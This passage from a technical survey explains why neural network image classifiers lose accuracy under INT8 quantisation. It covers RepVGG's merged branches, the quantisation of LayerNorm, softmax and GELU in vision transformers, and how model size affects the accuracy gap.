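MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet also contain squeeze-and-excitation blocks. These blocks average each channel over the whole image and pass the averages through two small layers to get one multiplier per channel, usually between 0 and 1. They then scale each channel by its multiplier.

This could amplify rounding errors, because an error in one multiplier affects a whole channel. With 255 steps between 0 and 1, the rounding error is at most 0.002, which is 10% of a multiplier of 0.02 but only 0.2% of a multiplier near 1. The effect on accuracy may still be small, because channels with tiny multipliers contribute little to the next layer.

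DEEPX's results suggest that squeeze-and-excitation blocks do little harm on their own. RegNetY networks are similar to RegNetX networks but add these blocks, and both families use ReLU. At the 400MF size, RegNetX lost 0.44 points and RegNetY lost 0.37. At the 800MF size, RegNetX lost 0.33 and RegNetY lost 0.30. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two families also differ in width and depth.

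Designers have dropped squeeze-and-excitation blocks mainly for reasons other than INT8 accuracy. Liu's team removed them from EfficientNet-Lite because some accelerators did not support them well. MobileNetEdgeTPU, a network for Google's Edge TPU accelerator, omits both squeeze-and-excitation and Swish because they tend to perform poorly on that hardware, according to Google Research's *Introducing the Next Generation of On-Device Vision Models*. EfficientNet-Lite is therefore evidence against Swish in INT8, but not against squeeze-and-excitation.

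On DEEPX's chip, MobileNetV3 lost 3.90 points, compared with 0.32 for MobileNetV2. MobileNetV3 differs from MobileNetV2 in its activation functions, its squeeze-and-excitation blocks and much of its layout, and separating their effects would require a test that changed one of these at a time.

### RepVGG and the cost of merging branches

RepVGG has the worst result in DEEPX's table, with RepVGG-A1 scoring 75.28% in FP32 and 9.72% on the chip for 320 × 320 images. After conversion, the network is a plain stack of 3 × 3 convolutions and ReLU, with no depthwise convolutions, Swish or attention, so the loss can't be predicted from its layer types.

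The cause lies in how RepVGG reaches that simple form. During training, each block has three parallel branches: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution and a direct copy of the input (the identity branch). Each branch has its own batch normalisation, and the block adds up the three results. After training, software merges them into one 3 × 3 convolution. The 1 × 1 weights go into the centre of the 3 × 3 filters, and the identity branch becomes a weight at the centre of each filter that copies one channel. This step is called reparameterisation. The merged weights are

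W = α₃W₃ + α₁W₁ + α₀I

where each α is that branch's γ / √(σ² + ε) and I is the copying filter. In FP32 the merged network gives the same output as the three branches and runs faster. The trouble starts only with quantisation.

In *Make RepVGG Greater Again*, Chu, Li and Zhang (2022) studied the INT8 accuracy drop in RepVGG-A0, the smallest version of RepVGG. Their reproduction of the model scored 72.2% in FP32 and 50.3% after INT8 quantisation with NVIDIA's PyTorch toolkit. They found no particular outliers in the merged weights, so they looked for the problem in the activations.

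RepVGG's INT8 accuracy loss was traced to its training penalty on large weights, which divides the size of the merged weights by the sum of the squared multipliers α₃ and α₁. Training can reduce this penalty by making the multipliers larger, which spreads the activations over a wider range and so increases the quantisation step. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, INT8 accuracy rose to 61.6%, while FP32 accuracy fell slightly to 71.7%.

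The ordinary penalty exposed a different problem, outliers in the merged weights. When ReLU sets a whole channel to zero, the variance in the identity branch's batch normalisation is also zero. With PyTorch's default ε of 0.00001, α₀ is then about 316γ. Chu and colleagues found maximum weights of 692 and 1,477 in the fifth and sixth layers. With a maximum of 1,477 and one scale for the layer, the step would be 11.6, and every weight smaller than 5.8 in magnitude would round to zero. With a separate scale for each filter, this would happen only in the filters with outliers.

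This is nearly the same failure that Sheng and colleagues found in MobileNetV1, where channels full of zeros also produced huge multipliers. RepVGG has a further problem because it sums branches. The batch normalisation offsets in the 3 × 3 and 1 × 1 branches are added to the same sum, so training adjusts them equally. Chu and colleagues prove that the two offsets stay equal and argue that adding branches with the same mean tends to widen the spread of the activations.

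They repaired the design in steps, retraining the network each time. Each row below adds one change to the row above:

| RepVGG-A0 version | FP32 (%) | INT8 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2 | 50.3 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary weight penalty | 71.7 | 61.6 | 10.1 |
| No batch normalisation in the identity branch | 70.7 | 62.5 | 8.2 |
| No batch normalisation in the 1 × 1 branch | 70.1 | 69.5 | 0.6 |
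| Batch normalisation after the addition | 72.2 | 70.4 | 1.8 |

Removing batch normalisation from the 1 × 1 branch made the biggest difference of the later steps. Making only this change to the original network also gave 69.5% accuracy in INT8. The final version has a larger gap than the one before it but is more accurate in both formats, so choosing by the smallest gap would select the worse network.

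Keeping the fifth and sixth layers in floating point raised INT8 accuracy only from 50.3% to 51.3%. That test used the original penalty, under which the weights had no outliers, so it doesn't test the outlier explanation directly. It does show that activation errors build up across many layers. With the ordinary penalty, the largest weights appeared in different layers in each of three training runs, so keeping a fixed set of layers in floating point wouldn't work either.

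The final design, QARepVGG, merges into the same kind of 3 × 3 convolutions as RepVGG and runs at the same speed. Its advantage holds for larger networks:

| Network size | RepVGG FP32 (%) | RepVGG INT8 (%) | QARepVGG FP32 (%) | QARepVGG INT8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 75.1 | 40.2 | 74.8 | 72.9 |
| B1 | 78.4 | 3.4 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| B1g4 | 77.6 | 0.55 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| B2 | 78.8 | 51.3 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
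| B2g4 | 78.5 | 13.7 | 78.4 | 77.7 |

The "g4" versions, which use grouped convolutions in some layers, do worse than the matching ordinary versions in RepVGG but slightly better in QARepVGG. The QARepVGG redesign also helped YOLOv6s, an object detector built from RepVGG blocks. INT8 quantisation lowered its average precision from 42.4 to 35.0 with the original blocks, and from 42.3 to 41.0 with the redesigned ones.

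The size of RepVGG's loss also depends on the conversion software. Chu and colleagues measured an INT8 accuracy of 3.4% for RepVGG-B1 with NVIDIA's toolkit, while *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures* (2022) gives 54.55% with a simple post-training method. Both are too low to use for a network that scores about 78% in FP32, but they differ by 51 points, so a poor result from one converter doesn't predict what another will produce.

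*Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures* proposes a different solution, RepOpt-VGG, which trains a plain network from the start. It builds the effect of the extra branches into the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, so there are no branches to merge. RepOpt-VGG-B1 fell only from 78.47% to 75.89% with PyTorch's post-training tools, and reached 78.24% with QAT. Chu and colleagues got a similar result for B1 but larger drops for smaller versions, with A0 falling from 70.3% to 64.8% and B0 from 73.8% to 62.6%. They found the results sensitive to the method's initial search for scaling factors. A rival team's reproduction may not show the method at its best, but it suggests that RepOpt-VGG is harder to train than QARepVGG.

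Both solutions require training a new network. *Towards Accurate Post-training Quantization for Reparameterized Models* (2024) instead tries to fix the conversion by inserting a layer that rescales and shifts the outputs of each convolution during calibration. It reports that batch normalisation after the addition, the last change in QARepVGG, improves accuracy but introduces larger outliers. These outliers may be why the last step in the A0 table widened the gap from 0.6 to 1.8 points. The method was accurate even at 6 bits, so an engineer who already has a trained network with merged branches may not need to retrain it.

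## Transformer classifiers: measured INT8 gaps and their causes

Standard vision transformers have no depthwise filters and no batch normalisation to fold, so they avoid the failures that cause large accuracy losses in MobileNet and RepVGG. Their weak points in INT8 are LayerNorm, softmax and GELU, whose activations fit badly on an evenly spaced grid. ViT-B scores 84.5% on ImageNet in FP32. With 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), it scores 84.3% when those three operations stay in floating point, but 23.6% when every operation is rounded using simple ranges.

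### DeiT-B under different methods

DeiT-B is a good reference network because most papers on the subject test it. It belongs to DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. Like ViT-B, it has 12 blocks and about 86 million weights. Each block has an attention part followed by a small two-layer network with GELU between the layers. Nearly all the weights are in linear layers, which multiply each token by a weight matrix.

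Published W8A8 results for DeiT-B differ in how much of the network runs in integers. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FQ-ViT*, rounded every operation to 8 bits and compared the usual calibration rules with their own method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Training Quantization for Vision Transformer*, left softmax and LayerNorm in floating point because they contain few weights and quantising them might greatly reduce accuracy. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Accurate Post-Training Quantization for Vision Transformer*, left GELU in floating point as well in their method, APQ-ViT. Two newer methods, *QUARK* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *TR-PTQ* (Levy, Teman and Pugachov, 2026), compute softmax, LayerNorm and GELU in integers.

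| Method | INT8 top-1 (%) | Gap (points) | Kept in floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-maximum ranges | 78.02 | 3.83 | nothing |
| Percentile ranges | 78.37 | 3.48 | nothing |
| Mean squared error ranges | 79.57 | 2.28 | nothing |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 80.48 | 1.37 | softmax, LayerNorm |
| FQ-ViT | 81.20 | 0.65 | no integer formula for GELU |
| TR-PTQ | 81.40 | 0.45 | nothing, but LayerNorm uses 12-bit integers |
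| QUARK | 81.52 | 0.33 | nothing |
| APQ-ViT | 81.72 | 0.08 | softmax, LayerNorm, GELU, inputs of the first and last layers |

The FP32 accuracy is 81.80% for APQ-ViT and 81.85% for the others. The figure for Liu and colleagues' method comes from Lin and colleagues' comparison. Liu and colleagues themselves report 81.29% at "about 8-bit", probably for a version that gives more bits to sensitive layers and fewer to others.

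APQ-ViT has the smallest gap, 0.08 points, but it keeps some operations in floating point, so an integer-only chip such as Arm's Ethos-U could not run it as tested. Most of its advantage also comes from keeping those operations in floating point. The same setup already scored 81.48%, a gap of 0.32 points, before Ding and colleagues added their two improvements. The 0.08-point gap is relevant for a GPU that can switch between formats, while the relevant gap for an integer-only chip is closer to the 0.33 to 0.65 points of QUARK, TR-PTQ and FQ-ViT.

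The order of those last three is less certain. QUARK and TR-PTQ differ by 60 images out of 50,000, which is close to the standard error of a single gap. Their baselines also need checking. On Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, QUARK lost 0.24 points, falling from its own FP32 baseline of 85.27% to 85.03%. Levy and colleagues list the 85.03% beside an FP32 figure of 83.60%, which makes the loss look like a gain of 1.4 points.

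### LayerNorm: a few channels with very wide ranges

Each token in a transformer is a list of numbers, and each position in that list is called a channel. DeiT-B has 768 channels. Lin and colleagues measured the range of each channel entering the last LayerNorm. In Swin-B, the widest channel had a range of 622.5 and the median channel had a range of 15.5. At the same depth in ResNet-152, the figures were 21.6 and 4.2.

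With a single scale, Swin-B's quantisation step must be at least 622.5/255, or 2.4, so the median channel covers only about six steps, compared with about fifty in ResNet-152. A separate scale for each channel would solve this, but LayerNorm adds values from all channels, so they need a shared scale, as the inputs of a convolution do.

FQ-ViT gets around this by giving each channel a factor that is a power of two:

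q = clip(round(x / (2^α × s)) + Z, 0, 255)

The step s is one eighth of the ordinary step, and each channel uses whichever α of 0, 1, 2 or 3 gives the smallest squared error on the calibration images. A channel with α = 3 has the ordinary step, and a channel with α = 0 has a step of s. In the Swin-B example, s is about 0.31, so the median channel can cover about fifty steps, like the median channel in ResNet-152. Before adding the channels together, the chip subtracts the zero point and shifts each integer left by α bits, which puts them on the same scale without multiplication.

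The effect is largest where the ordinary rules fail. Lin and colleagues give these top-1 accuracies with every operation rounded to 8 bits:

| Method | DeiT-B (%) | ViT-B (%) | Swin-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 81.85 | 84.53 | 83.60 |
| Minimum-maximum | 78.02 | 23.64 | 25.58 |
| Moving average | 78.82 | 30.30 | 28.00 |
| Percentile | 78.37 | 46.69 | 40.93 |
| Mean squared error | 79.57 | 73.39 | 48.55 |
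| FQ-ViT | 81.20 | 83.31 | 82.97 |

In the ablation on ViT-B, adding FQ-ViT's components to min-max calibration raised accuracy from 23.64% to 83.31% and increased computation by about 0.001%. That small increase is consistent with the bit shifts for LayerNorm, so the power-of-two factors seem to account for nearly all of the 60-point recovery. Allowing α to exceed 3 brought almost no further gain.

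Percentile clipping loses little when it removes rare spikes. It helps less here because the wide channels are wide for most images, so clipping distorts them for every token in those images.

LayerNorm outputs have a similar problem. After normalising a token, LayerNorm multiplies each channel by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset β, so some channels have much wider ranges than others. According to Zhao and colleagues, the extremes of some channels exceed those of others by orders of magnitude.

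RepQ-ViT, a 2023 method, quantises LayerNorm outputs using scale reparameterisation. *AIQViT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as calibrating with one scale per channel, then converting these to a single scale for the layer. The conversion works because the output goes straight into linear layers. Suppose one channel reaches 8, another reaches 0.5, and the common range is 2. RepQ-ViT divides LayerNorm's γ and β by 4 for the first channel and multiplies the next layers' weights for that channel by 4. For the second channel, it does the reverse. The FP32 network's output stays the same, and both channels now fill the range.

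This resembles cross-layer equalisation in convolutional networks, but it doesn't need ReLU, because no activation function comes between LayerNorm and the linear layers. The drawback is that some of the next layers' weights grow, which can widen their quantisation step.

The evidence for scale reparameterisation comes mainly from lower bit widths. *FIMA-Q* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeiT-B with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) scored 75.61% with RepQ-ViT and 64.39% with an earlier method, PTQ4ViT. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the 11-point difference isn't due to reparameterisation alone.

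On an integer-only chip, γ must also be an integer, and Levy and colleagues found that rounding it can reduce accuracy more than rounding the activations. A few values of γ are far larger than the rest, so a range that covers them leaves only a few integers for the others. In a test on a language transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.57% in FP32, 53.48% with the ordinary range for γ, and 83.65% with a range from a short search. The search minimises the rounding error relative to the spread of the values and needs no calibration images. An image classifier may lose less accuracy than the language model did, but the same check takes little effort.

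### Softmax: many weights smaller than one step

DeiT-B's attention layers work on 197 tokens: 196 image patches and one token used for classification. For each token, softmax produces 197 weights that add up to 1, so the average weight is 1/197, or 0.0051. An 8-bit grid from 0 to 1 has a step of 1/255, or 0.0039. The average weight is about 1.3 steps, and any weight below 0.002 rounds to zero.

If all 197 weights were equal, each would round down to one step and they would add up to 0.77 instead of 1, shrinking the layer's output by 23%. Real attention is less even. Zhao and colleagues found that 96.63% of the weights in DeiT-S, a smaller DeiT, were below 0.1, and that the other 3.37% carried the important links between tokens. The grid represents those large weights well, so rounding mostly affects weights that contribute little individually.

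Researchers have built several grids for this distribution. The **logarithmic grid** stores a weight a as the integer q = round(−log₂ a), which stands for 2^−q. A weight of 0.001 becomes 2^−10, or 0.00098, where the ordinary grid would give zero. However, the logarithmic grid is coarse near the top of the range, where 0.7 becomes 0.5 and 0.75 becomes 1. Multiplying by a power of two is a bit shift, so the next step of attention also takes less computation.

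The **twin uniform grid**, from PTQ4ViT, has a fine grid for small weights and a coarse grid for large ones. For example, 128 integers could cover 0 to 1 in steps of 0.0078, and the other 128 could cover 0 to 0.0625 in steps of 0.0005. The average weight of 0.0051 would then be about ten steps on the fine grid. One bit records which grid a weight belongs to.

Ding and colleagues argue for something simpler, a single uniform grid that ends at the largest weight seen rather than at 1. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.2, the step is 0.0008 and the average weight is about six steps. Their reasoning is that attention depends on the few large weights, so these deserve fine steps more than the many small ones do. They compared the three grids on DeiT-B with all weights and activations at the same bit width:

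| Grid for the attention weights | 8 bits (%) | 6 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 81.70 | 80.34 | 60.91 |
| Twin uniform | 81.70 | 80.37 | 60.02 |
| Uniform up to the largest weight | 81.72 | 80.42 | 67.48 |

At 8 bits the results differ by ten images, too few to show that any grid is better. At 4 bits the plain grid is ahead by more than six points. Jiang and colleagues make a similar criticism of logarithmic grids, which use many of their levels for weights near zero that carry little information.

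The logarithmic grid does much better when only the attention weights are reduced to 4 bits and everything else stays at 8. In tests by Lin and colleagues, DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT, scored 8.69% with a uniform grid from 0 to 1 and 71.07% with FQ-ViT's logarithmic grid. The uniform grid gives a single integer to nearly all weights below 1/16, which make up about 98.8% of the weights in ViT-L, the large version of ViT. The logarithmic grid spreads them over 12 integers. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit attention weights halves the memory they use, but it lowered FQ-ViT's accuracy on DeiT-B slightly, from 81.20% to 80.85%.

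Rounding inside softmax also has little effect on accuracy. When Levy and colleagues reduced the scores entering the exponential from 8 bits to 4, DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.21% to 80.53%. Softmax divides by the total, which cancels part of any error, and scores far below the highest contribute almost nothing however coarsely the chip rounds them. Accuracy was more sensitive to errors in subtracting the highest score. Such an error shifts every score by the same amount, which softmax would normally cancel, but the shift can push scores outside the range that the chip's approximation handles well.

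### GELU: a short negative side and a long positive one

GELU's outputs are lopsided in the same way as Swish's. If a layer's outputs run from −0.17 to 10, an asymmetric 8-bit grid has a step of 0.04, so the negative side gets about four integers. A symmetric grid has a step of 0.079 and uses only about two of its 127 negative integers. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in DeiT, where the negative outputs form a sharp peak near −0.1 and the positive ones form a long tail.

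PTQ4ViT also uses twin uniform grids for GELU outputs, one for negative values and one for positive values. With 128 integers for each side, the negative step in the example falls to about 0.0013, while the positive step is 0.079, so small values gain precision and large ones lose it. In Ding and colleagues' tests, PTQ4ViT scored 81.48% on DeiT-B at W8A8, a gap of 0.32 points. That gap includes all sources of rounding error, so the twin grid for GELU can have caused at most a small loss at 8 bits.

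QUARK groups channels with similar distributions and gives each group its own scale. Each scale is a base scale multiplied by a power of two, so the chip can align the groups with bit shifts, much as FQ-ViT does for LayerNorm. The converter sorts the channels into groups during calibration, so the sorting adds no inference time.

A second source of error appears when a chip replaces GELU with a simpler formula, commonly x × sigmoid(1.702x). At x = −2, GELU gives −0.046 and the formula gives −0.064, an error of about 40%. A network trained with the exact GELU has not been adjusted for this difference. Levy and colleagues replaced only GELU in DeiT-T, using 8-bit inputs and outputs and a 4-bit exponential, and left everything else in floating point. Accuracy fell from 72.21% to 71.07%. When they divided the range from −5 to 5 into ten segments, each with its own constant in place of 1.702,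 accuracy recovered to 72.13%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the formula rather than from rounding GELU's asymmetric outputs.

### Integer-only transformers

Keeping softmax, LayerNorm and GELU in floating point protects accuracy but can slow the network down. A chip that computes attention in integers has to convert the attention scores to floating point for softmax, then convert the resulting weights back to integers. If the floating-point unit is on a separate processor, the data must also move between the two processors, as happened when DEEPX's compiler left most of the DETR detector's transformer on the CPU. Zhao and colleagues found that, in a small vision transformer running on a programmable chip, the floating-point operations took up a much larger share of the running time once the linear layers were in INT8.

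FQ-ViT shows how LayerNorm can run in integers. Let X be a token's integers after the shifts, C the number of channels, M₁ the sum of the integers and M₂ the sum of their squares. The normalised value of a channel is then

(C × X − M₁) / √(C × M₂ − M₁²)

The scale s cancels because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction. This only works if every channel has the same scale, which is why FQ-ViT needs the power-of-two factors. The remaining operations are an integer square root and a division. QUARK and TR-PTQ replace the division by subtracting two logarithms and exponentiating the result, which takes fewer hardware resources.

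Softmax needs an exponential. FQ-ViT takes its approximation from I-BERT, an integer-only version of the BERT language model. After the usual subtraction of the highest score, it writes each score x as p − z × ln 2, where z is a whole number and p lies between −ln 2 and 0. The exponential is then e^p shifted right by z bits, and a quadratic approximates e^p:

e^p ≈ 0.3585 × (p + 1.353)² + 0.344

For x = −2, z is 2 and p is −0.614. The quadratic gives 0.540, and shifting that right by two bits gives 0.1350. The true value is 0.1353. Lin and colleagues report a maximum error of 0.0019, half of an 8-bit step.

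I-ViT, the best-known integer-only vision transformer, uses similar shift-based formulas for softmax and GELU but, unlike QUARK, TR-PTQ and FQ-ViT, requires further training with the rounding simulated. Levy and colleagues list two other methods without retraining, both from 2023, that scored 80.74% and 81.12% on DeiT-B, so the best gap for a nearly or fully integer DeiT-B has shrunk from 0.65 points in 2021 to 0.33 in 2025. Levy and colleagues ran their own accuracy tests on GPUs with 100 calibration images, and a chip with different rounding could score differently.

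TR-PTQ is integer-only, but its LayerNorm uses 12-bit integers because the mean, the variance and the learned factors vary too widely for 8 bits. The 0.45-point gap may therefore not hold on a chip that supports only 8-bit activations.

### Which cause matters most at 8 bits

APQ-ViT computes softmax, LayerNorm and GELU in floating point but still rounds their outputs to 8 bits, because the next multiplication takes 8-bit inputs. DeiT-B lost 0.08 points and ViT-B lost 0.28, including any loss from rounding the weights. So at 8 bits, uneven LayerNorm outputs, tiny attention weights and lopsided GELU outputs together reduce accuracy by at most a few tenths of a point if the ranges are well chosen.

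ViT-B loses 0.28 points of accuracy with APQ-ViT but 61 points with the ordinary calibration rules in Lin and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that APQ-ViT does not round the inputs of LayerNorm, while those tests do. LayerNorm inputs are therefore the first thing to check when a fully quantised transformer loses most of its accuracy.

A newer experiment blames the linear layers instead. Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, moved the operations of a ViT-B into INT8 one type at a time and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images:

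| Operations in INT8 | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | – |
| Linear layers | 95.9 | 3.2 |
| Linear layers, LayerNorm | 95.8 | 3.3 |
| Linear layers, LayerNorm, GELU | 95.9 | 3.2 |
| Linear layers, LayerNorm, GELU, softmax | 96.1 | 3.0 |

The linear layers account for the whole gap, and the other operations change accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 points in either direction. Shalby and colleagues also compared the activations of the INT8 and FP32 networks before fine-tuning. The similarity between the two sets of activations, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was 0.977 after the first layer, 0.64 after the third block and below 0.01 after the sixth. They attribute the drop to rounding errors that compound over about 72 rounding steps.

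However, this experiment used a much coarser scheme than ordinary post-training quantisation. Every scale is a power of two, which can make the step almost twice as large as necessary, and each weight matrix has a single scale. The network was also trained in INT8, with a simpler optimiser than transformers normally use, while the FP32 figure comes from an earlier study, so part of the 3.2-point loss may come from the training. That earlier study's integer method, which kept the weights in FP32 between updates and softmax in floating point, lost only 0.3 points. The text and the table's caption also disagree on whether the accuracies were measured before or after fine-tuning. They were probably measured after it, when the weights had already adapted, because a similarity below 0.01 is unlikely to leave 96% accuracy.

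Some of the accuracy loss that the table lists for the linear layers may also come from uneven channels in LayerNorm's inputs. The caption describes the weights and activations as INT8 in all rows. If so, a floating-point LayerNorm still received rounded inputs, and the loss from that rounding would appear in the row for the linear layers.

Levy and colleagues also found that linear layers caused much of the loss in language transformers. On the sentence-pair task, accuracy fell by 2.6 points when everything was quantised and by 1.1 points when the linear layers stayed in FP32. APQ-ViT gives more direct evidence for image classifiers at W8A8, and it reports an accuracy loss from quantising the linear layers of well below half a point.

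These results suggest checking LayerNorm's inputs and γ first, then the GELU approximation, then the weight scales of the linear layers. A special grid for softmax is unlikely to help at 8 bits.

### Hybrids of convolution and attention

Many transformers for phones mix convolutions with attention, and they can have the quantisation problems of both. FastViT-SA12, for example, uses convolutions in its first three stages and attention in the last. Its accuracy falls 3.1 points, from 79.7% in FP32 to 76.6% in INT8 on a Hailo chip. Attention is only one possible cause, since FastViT also uses depthwise convolutions and GELU, and merges parallel branches after training as RepVGG does.

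*Q-HyViT* (2023) found that earlier post-training methods lost a lot of accuracy on several hybrid families, including MobileViT, Mobile-Former and EfficientFormer, even at 8 bits. RepQ-ViT, which works well on ordinary vision transformers, lost the most on Mobile-Former. The paper attributes this to activations that change in ways scale reparameterisation can't adapt to. Methods designed for ViT and DeiT therefore need testing on each hybrid.

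Removing softmax doesn't solve the problem either. EfficientViT replaces it with linear attention, which avoids the exponential. According to *Trio-ViT* (2024), plain 8-bit uniform quantisation of EfficientViT still produces NaN instead of a prediction. A likely cause is that a small divisor in linear attention rounds to zero. *Trio-ViT* needed separate methods for uneven channels, uneven filters and values that suit a logarithmic grid. Linear attention may also be less robust to quantisation in general. MobileViTv2, which uses it, lost more accuracy than MobileViTv1 at the same model size in *Q-HyViT*'s tests.

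### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

*Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) describes transformers as considerably harder to quantise than convolutional networks because of LayerNorm, softmax and GELU. Whether this holds depends on the conversion method, the bit width and the convolutional network used for comparison.

With ordinary calibration rules and every operation in 8 bits, transformers lose more accuracy than ResNets. ResNet-50 usually loses between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, while in Lin and colleagues' tests DeiT-B lost at least 2.3 points and ViT-B at least 11. But simple calibration also fails on some convolutional networks. Inception v4 fell to the accuracy of random guessing with minimum-maximum ranges, and so did MobileNet with one weight scale per layer.

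With a suitable method, the difference at W8A8 mostly disappears. Ding and colleagues report an average loss of about 0.23 points over ten versions of ViT, DeiT and Swin, similar to a ResNet's, but they kept softmax, LayerNorm and GELU in floating point, which makes the loss somewhat smaller. The three base networks in FQ-ViT lost between 0.6 and 1.2 points. That is more than ResNet-50 lost, in the same range as MobileNetV2 after plain conversion with TensorRT, and much less than the 5.3 points EfficientNet-B0 lost with the same conversion.

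The comparison is still biased, because most of the transformer results come from research code on GPUs, whereas the convolutional results come from released converters and real INT8 runtimes. A conversion tool's default settings may not apply FQ-ViT's or APQ-ViT's methods to a transformer.

At lower bit widths, transformers lose accuracy much faster, even with APQ-ViT:

| Weights and activations | DeiT-B (%) | ViT-B (%) |
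|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 81.80 | 84.54 |
| 8 bits | 81.72 | 84.26 |
| 6 bits | 80.42 | 82.21 |
| 4 bits | 67.48 | 41.41 |

Newer methods have recovered much of the 4-bit loss. *QUASAR* (Lee, Chang and Yeh, 2026) started from RepQ-ViT, which scored 68.5% on ViT-B at W4A4. It estimated each linear layer's quantisation error from the layer's input, using 512 training images, and added a correction to the output. This raised accuracy to 81.42% without retraining, about three points below FP32, but increased the model's size from 45 to 215 megabytes. A compressed version scored 80.26% at 55 megabytes. The same kind of correction brought a 4-bit ResNet-50 only to 68.72%. The ResNet-50 starting point used a different calibration method, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that convolutional networks are always easier to quantise to 4 bits.

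## Model size and training recipe

Larger versions of a classifier often lose less accuracy in INT8 than smaller ones, but the benefit levels off quickly, and with some conversion tools the larger versions lose more. The training recipe also affects how much accuracy a model loses. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights lose 0.37 points more than its older ones, as large as the difference in accuracy loss between the smallest and largest DeiT in a recent test. Designers often train the larger models in a family differently, so the effects of size and training are hard to separate.

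### Gaps by width and depth

The chip maker Hailo publishes the accuracies of many classifiers, both in floating point and on its Hailo-15L and Hailo-15H processors. The table shows them alongside PyTorch's figures and the transformer results collected by Levy and colleagues. Each row lists networks from smallest to largest.

| Networks | What grows | Conversion | Gaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
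| ShuffleNetV2 0.5×, 1.0×, 1.5×, 2.0× | width | PyTorch, CPU | 2.58, 1.00, 0.94, 0.88 |
| DeiT tiny, small, base | width | TR-PTQ | 0.82, 0.58, 0.45 |
| DeiT tiny, small, base | width | FQ-ViT | 0.60, 0.68, 0.65 |
| Swin tiny, small, base | depth, then width | TR-PTQ | 0.65, 0.40, 0.42 |
| DeiT tiny, small, base | width | Hailo-15H | 0.5, 0.7, 1.1 |
| DeiT small, base | width | Hailo-15L | 0.6, 1.8 |
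| ViT tiny, small, base, large | width, then both | Hailo-15H | 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 |
| ViT base, large | both | Hailo-15L | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Swin tiny, small | depth | Hailo-15H | 1.9, 3.1 |
| ResNet-18, 34, 50 | depth | Hailo-15L | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 |

ShuffleNetV2 has 16 blocks at every width, so only the number of channels changes. Doubling the width from 0.5× to 1.0× cuts the accuracy loss by more than half, and doubling it again cuts the loss by only another 0.12 points. The 1.5× and 2.0× versions differ by 34 images out of 50,000, which could be chance.

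According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.shufflenetv2*, the 0.5× and 1.0× ShuffleNetV2 weights come from an outside project that reproduced the original paper, while PyTorch trained the 1.5× and 2.0× versions with its own newer recipe. The step from 1.0× to 1.5× therefore changes both the width and the training recipe. If the newer recipe makes networks harder to quantise, as it seems to for ResNet-50, the table understates the benefit of width at that step.

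DeiT is a cleaner test of width because its three sizes all have 12 blocks, with 192, 384 and 768 channels, and largely share a training recipe. Levy and colleagues compare five 8-bit conversion methods on these models, and whether a larger model loses less accuracy depends on the method. The accuracy loss shrinks steadily with size for three methods, including TR-PTQ. It hardly changes for FQ-ViT, and for a 2023 method it is 1.13, 1.36 and 1.11 points at the three sizes.

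Depth doesn't have a consistent effect either. Swin-S has the same width as Swin-T but twice as many blocks, and it lost less accuracy with four of the five methods. Swin-B, which is wider than Swin-S but no deeper, lost between 0.02 and 0.21 points more than Swin-S with the same four methods. On the Hailo-15H, Swin-S lost 1.2 points more than Swin-T. DEEPX's ResNets lose more accuracy as depth increases, but PyTorch's older ResNet-50 loses slightly less than its ResNet-18.

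### Why size can help

Each output of a layer is a sum of products, with at least one product for each input channel. Suppose a sum has n products, each with a useful part s and a random rounding error of typical size e. If the useful parts have the same sign, they add up to n × s. The errors partly cancel and add up to only about √n × e, so the relative error is

e / (s × √n)

DeiT-B has four times as many channels as DeiT-T, so by this estimate its relative error is half as large. The estimate assumes that several channels carry similar information. If the useful signals in the channels had random signs, they would cancel as much as the errors do, and extra channels wouldn't reduce the relative error.

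Larger networks are also usually more accurate and have wider logit margins, so a quantisation error of the same size changes fewer predictions. ShuffleNetV2's FP32 accuracy rises from 60.6% to 76.2% across its four widths, and its margins probably widen too. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much of the smaller gap comes from wider margins and how much from averaging.

### Why it can fail

Every layer adds rounding error. If these errors are independent and similar in size, doubling the number of layers increases their total by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. ViT-L has twice as many blocks as ViT-B (24 versus 12) but only a third more channels. The extra channels would reduce the relative error by a factor of about 1.15, so this rough estimate predicts a slightly larger accuracy loss for ViT-L. Hailo's figures show an equal loss on one chip and a slightly smaller one on the other, so the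 estimate is too simple to predict individual results reliably.

Larger transformers can also produce more extreme activations. In *Colinearity Decay*, Tong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained ViTs of three sizes on ImageNet with DeiT's recipe. The largest value produced by any block was 33 in the tiny network, 156 in the small one and 251 in the base one. A single 8-bit scale covering −251 to 251 has a step of about 2.0, compared with 0.26 for −33 to 33.

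The larger networks still lost less accuracy. With 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), the losses from the smallest network to the largest were 18.8, 10.6 and 5.0 points using RepQ-ViT, which rescales LayerNorm's outputs. They were 10.1, 5.9 and 2.9 points using APHQ-ViT, a newer method that also adjusts each block to reproduce its original output. This is the strongest evidence that size itself helps, because the three networks had the same training recipe, depth and quantisation method. At 8 bits, however, the effect is much smaller and less regular.

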